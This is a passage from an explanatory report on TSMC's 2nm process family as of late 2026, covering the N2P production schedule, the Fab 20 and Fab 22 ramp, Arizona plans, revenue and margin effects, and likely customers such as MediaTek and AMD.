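Jaykihn later revised the claim, changing the process to "N2P V2, not N2X", according to an August 18 update to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's next-gen Nova Lake chips may skip game-boosting X3D cache rival*. TSMC's technology page lists no process called N2P V2, so the correction is hard to interpret. It could refer to a later revision of N2P or to an internal name.

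Reports in November suggested that Intel would make at least some Razor Lake models itself rather than at TSMC. In *Intel Razor Lake*, Schilling reported that a version with 12 performance cores would use 18A-P, an improved form of Intel's own 18A process. Schilling repeated this on November 28 in *Razor Lake-S* and added that the chip would have 120 megabytes of level-3 cache.

The August and November reports could both be right, because Intel often builds a processor family from several pieces of silicon made on different processes. But all the reports are based on leaks. Intel has not announced which process it will use for Razor Lake, and the only source to connect the family with N2X has withdrawn the claim.

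## Factories, output and customers from late 2025 to December 2026

TSMC makes its 2nm chips at two new chip factories, or fabs, in Taiwan: Fab 22 in the southern city of Kaohsiung and Fab 20 in Baoshan, near Hsinchu. It builds each fab in phases, separate production buildings that open one after another. N2 entered volume production in the fourth quarter of 2025. Industry sources cited in a SemiWiki report said production began at Fab 22, with Fab 20 to follow. This order was a little surprising because Fab 20 is next to the research center where TSMC developed the process.

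By April 2026 both sites were increasing their output, according to MarketBeat's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Q1 Earnings Call Highlights*. Wei told analysts in October that several phases at each site were ramping up N2 with good yields (Chinese transcript, Wallstreetcn, 2026).

### Whether N2P is in volume production

TSMC scheduled N2P for the second half of 2026, and Wei repeated that date in October 2025, according to TrendForce. The company does not appear to have announced that production has started. In his prepared remarks for the July and October 2026 earnings calls, Wei spoke of N2 and the "N2 family" but did not mention N2P by name.

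Products are better evidence of whether TSMC kept to its schedule. MediaTek announced its N2P phone chip, the Dimensity 9600 Pro, in September 2026, and Vivo built it into a flagship phone. A wafer on a leading process typically spends three to four months in the fab, and packaging and testing take several more weeks, so TSMC must have started the wafers for an autumn phone by about May. The finished chips would have left the fab around the third quarter, as the schedule required.

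TSMC's inventory followed the same pattern. It rose by 7 days to 87 in the second quarter, mainly because of the N2 ramp (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026), then fell to 82 days in the third quarter as shipments increased. Stockpiling unfinished wafers before the autumn phone launches would have this effect, although the stock would include wafers for N2 as well as N2P.

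N2P is very likely in volume production. TSMC has not said where, but Fab 20 and Fab 22 are the only sites where it has reported making 2nm chips, and N2P is so similar to N2 that TSMC has little reason to make it in a separate building.

### Arizona and Taiwan's limits on overseas production

TSMC does not yet make 2nm chips in Arizona. Its first fab there makes 4nm-class chips, and its second will make 3nm chips. The second building is complete, and TSMC is installing the equipment. In October Wei expected volume production there to begin in the third quarter of 2027, slightly earlier than planned.

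In 2025 TSMC assigned N2 and A16 to its third and fourth Arizona fabs. Under its agreement with the US government, the third was to start production by the end of the decade, but Wei later said the company was trying to start sooner. He expected Arizona to have about 30% of TSMC's capacity for 2nm and more advanced processes once all the planned fabs were complete.

In July 2026, TSMC added $100 billion to its Arizona plans, partly for several more fabs at 2nm and below, bringing the total to $265 billion. Wei said that TSMC had a plan for opening the new fabs but no firm schedule, because the pace depends on the market and customers. In October, he said that TSMC was also assessing sites in Texas. These projects are unlikely to add to the supply of N2P in 2027.

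Taiwan's government also limits which processes TSMC can take abroad. In late 2025 a deputy minister at the National Science and Technology Council described an "N-2" rule, under which an overseas fab must be at least two generations behind the company's most advanced technology in Taiwan. The previous rule required a gap of one generation.

The effect on Arizona depends on what counts as a generation. If only full nodes count, N2 would be just one generation behind when A14 enters production in 2028, and would have to stay in Taiwan until A14 had a successor. If A16 also counts, N2 would be two generations behind, and TSMC could make it abroad in 2028.

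The second Arizona fab's timetable fits the looser count better. The fab is due to start making 3nm chips in 2027, when N2 will be the latest full node in volume production and A16 will be new. N3 will be two generations behind only if officials count A16, or if they already count A14 while it is in trial production.

### The size of the ramp

TSMC reports the revenue share of its 2nm technology every quarter. The figures below come from its July and October earnings calls.

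| | Second quarter 2026 | Third quarter 2026 | Fourth quarter 2026, forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total revenue | $40.2 billion | $46.7 billion | $52.3–54.3 billion |
| 2nm share of wafer revenue | 3% | 8% | no forecast |
| Gross margin | 67.7% | 66.4% | 65–67% |

Wafer revenue excludes services such as packaging, so it is somewhat smaller than total revenue. Applying the shares to total revenue therefore gives upper limits of about $1.2 billion for 2nm in the second quarter and $3.7 billion in the third. Because TSMC rounds the shares to whole percentages, the true increase could be from 2.5 to 4 times.

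TSMC does not publish how many wafers it makes on each process. *TSMC’s 2nm Production Is In Full Swing* (Sohail, 2026) reported in July that one plant had reached 20,000 wafers a month. At the time, press estimates of total 2nm capacity at the end of the year were around 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month. In late September, Le Comptoir du Hardware's *TSMC muscle encore sa production de puces en 2 nm* (2026) reported that TSMC had raised its year-end target by 20%, to 120,000 wafers a month.

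Press reports commonly put the price of a 2nm wafer near $30,000. At that price, the third quarter's revenue of $3.7 billion would pay for about 123,000 wafers, or 41,000 a month. That is only a third of the reported target for the end of the year.

Both numbers can be right, because wafers sold in the third quarter entered the fab in the spring, when TSMC had less equipment, and because capacity is the number of wafers a fab could process, not the number it sells. If TSMC can process 120,000 wafers a month by December and fills that capacity, 2nm revenue should reach about $10.8 billion a quarter in the first half of 2027, or roughly 20% of the revenue TSMC forecast for the fourth quarter of 2026. If 2nm's share of revenue instead stays near 10% through the middle of 2027, that would suggest the press estimates were too high.

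Wei expects the annual capacity of the N2 family to more than double in 2027. Capacity was low for much of 2026, so doubling the annual total would take a much smaller increase over the level at the end of that year. For example, if capacity rose steadily from 20,000 wafers a month in January 2026 to 120,000 in December, the average for the year would be 70,000. Doubling that would take an average of 140,000 a month in 2027, only 17% above the December level.

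TSMC has also raised its plans for 2nm capacity during the year. On the July call, an analyst recalled a chart from the company's symposium that showed this capacity growing by around 70% a year from 2026 to 2028, nearly tripling over the two years. Wei replied that the figure was now bigger.

A tape-out is the handover of a finished chip design for manufacture. By July, customers had taped out four times as many designs for N2 as they had for 3nm at the same stage, according to *TSMC says 2nm has four times as many tape-outs as 3nm* (Wang, 2026). Tape-outs are a good measure of how widely customers have adopted a process but a poor guide to wafer volume, because a flagship phone chip and a specialized networking chip each count once, although the phone chip may need many times more wafers.

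### Margins and prices

The increase in 2nm production has lowered TSMC's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, which fell by 1.3 percentage points in the third quarter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Q3 net profit hits new quarterly high* (2026) attributed the fall to higher 2nm shipments, as did TSMC. In July the company had forecast that 2nm would reduce its gross margin by 3 to 4 percentage points in the second half of the year, and that cost savings and strong demand would offset part of this.

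New processes usually have this effect. The equipment for a 2nm fab costs billions of dollars, and TSMC has to spread that cost over few wafers until the fab is busy. Early wafers also yield fewer good chips and need more engineering work.

TSMC's forecast suggests that its first 2nm wafers earn a much lower margin than its other products. If they brought in 8% of revenue and lowered the company's margin by 3 to 4 points, their margin would have been about 20 to 32%, compared with about 70% for everything else TSMC sells, a gap of 38 to 50 points. These figures are approximate because they treat the share of wafer revenue as a share of all revenue and apply a half-year forecast to one quarter.

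Wei expects the low margin to be temporary. In July 2025 he said that 2nm would be more profitable than 3nm because its price is higher, according to Asia Business Daily's *Taiwan's TSMC to Begin Mass Production of 2nm Chips as Scheduled*. But TSMC expects its overseas fabs to lower its gross margin by nearly 2 percentage points in 2026 and by 3 to 4 points within the next several years.

Higher prices could offset some of these costs. 三立新聞網's *台積Q3法說／估全年營收成長44% 魏哲家曝晶圓定價*, a Taiwanese television report on the October call, mentioned market talk of significant price rises for mature and advanced processes. Wei gave no figure but did not rule out an increase. He said prices were flexible and varied with the technology and the place of production. Customers may therefore pay more for a 2nm wafer from Arizona than for the same wafer from Kaohsiung.

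In July, Wei had said that TSMC would not suddenly multiply its prices, as he suggested memory makers had done, because its customers could not survive that. The second-quarter accounts also show no surge in prices. S&P Global (2026) found that TSMC shipped 4.8% more wafers than analysts had expected but at a lower average price than they had forecast, so volume was the main reason that earnings beat expectations. 2nm was still a very small part of sales that quarter.

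The reported price of about $30,000 per wafer is for 2nm in general. Any premium for N2P over N2 is not public, but it would affect how quickly customers move to N2P.

### The customers

MediaTek is the clearest example of an N2P customer. In September 2025 it announced that it had taped out a flagship chip on TSMC's "enhanced" 2nm process, for release at the end of 2026. The speed and power gains it quoted are TSMC's figures for N2P, not N2. Later coverage named the process as N2P. One of these articles, Design & Reuse's *TSMC Scores Another 2nm Win*, identified the chip as the Dimensity 9600 Pro.

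AMD has confirmed that it uses TSMC's 2nm technology but has not named N2P. In April 2025 it announced that its Venice server processor was the first HPC chip to be taped out on N2. In January 2026 it said that the MI455X, an AI accelerator in its MI450 series, combines 2nm and 3nm dies.

Venice probably began on the original N2, since AMD had working chips more than a year before N2P was due. AMD could move later production to N2P with the same layout, so "2nm" in its descriptions could mean either process. The company has no strong reason to disclose which one it uses.

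Fujitsu has described the computing parts of Monaka, its Arm-based server processor, as 2nm silicon, and uses Broadcom's packaging technology to stack them on top of memory. Public descriptions do not specify which version of the 2nm process Monaka uses.

The evidence about Apple, Qualcomm and Google is weaker. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo forecast in 2024 that Apple would use 2nm chips in the iPhone 18 Pro, and the Taiwanese press reported in 2025 that Apple had reserved about half of the first N2 capacity. Before Qualcomm's 2026 flagship chip launched, reports said it would use N2P. Other reports said Google's Tensor G6 phone chip would use TSMC's 2nm technology. Such reports are often right about the node, because many suppliers have to prepare for a large phone order, but less reliable about the variant.

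Amazon and Microsoft were still introducing accelerators they described as 3nm when N2 production began to ramp up. Amazon released Trainium3 in December 2025, and Microsoft announced Maia 200 in January 2026. Any 2nm accelerator from either company is likely to be a successor to these chips.

In September 2025, an executive at KLA, which makes inspection tools for chip fabs, said that about 15 customers were designing for N2, about ten of them for high-performance computing. The executive did not name the customers or say how many were using N2 and how many N2P.

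Nvidia, the largest seller of AI accelerators, may skip N2P for its main AI processors. Its Rubin generation uses 3nm chips. Taiwanese press reports, based on unnamed sources, have named Nvidia as the first customer for A16, TSMC's process with backside power, which it would use for the Feynman generation planned for 2028.

N2P could still have a large role in AI data centers. Wei said in July that AI agents, which carry out long tasks, were increasing demand for general-purpose processors alongside accelerators. Many of those processors don't need backside power. N2P is also available sooner than A16, which matters to a company that wants to ship a custom accelerator in 2027. But without Nvidia's largest chips, N2P is more likely to become the main process for phones and general-purpose processors than for AI accelerators.

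### Competition for the same production lines

N2 and N2P use almost entirely the same manufacturing capacity. The same layout works for both, so they should need much the same equipment, and a wafer that TSMC starts on N2P most likely replaces one it could have started on N2. A shift from N2 to N2P would therefore not require a new fab or increase the total number of wafers.

A16 competes with N2P and N2X for part of the production line, because it should use many of the same tools to make the transistors. It also needs additional equipment for the back of the wafer. If the shared tools are the bottleneck, each A16 wafer displaces one N2P wafer, but if the backside equipment is scarcer, A16 output will stop growing before it takes much capacity from N2P.

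TSMC does not have enough capacity to meet demand for 3nm and more advanced chips. Asked in July whether demand was 30 to 50% above supply, Wei declined to give a number but called the gap "very big". In October he said he could not tell whether it would widen or narrow, because customers kept raising their orders while TSMC expanded (郑, 2026, *台积电季度净利润创新高，AI需求旺盛、加速全球扩产*).

TSMC told analysts in July that it was already working with customers to divide wafers among general-purpose processors, graphics processors and custom accelerators. A server needs these chips in a certain ratio, so an accelerator is of little use if its accompanying processor is late. TSMC's allocation of wafers may therefore affect N2P's volume as much as the number of designs does.

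TSMC's accounts do not show how much of this volume is N2P. The 8% share in the third quarter covers all 2nm technology, and the forecast for 2027 covers the entire N2 family, which will by then include A16. If N2P replaces N2 wafer for wafer at a similar price, reported 2nm revenue will not change.

The revenue breakdown by product type does not solve the problem. Between the second and third quarters, smartphone revenue rose by about $1 billion and 2nm revenue by up to $2.5 billion, but the difference need not have come from HPC. When a phone maker replaces a 3nm chip with a 2nm one, 2nm revenue rises by the full price of the new chip, while smartphone revenue rises only by the difference in price between the two chips. Phones could therefore account for all of the increase in 2nm revenue, some of it on N2 and some on N2P.
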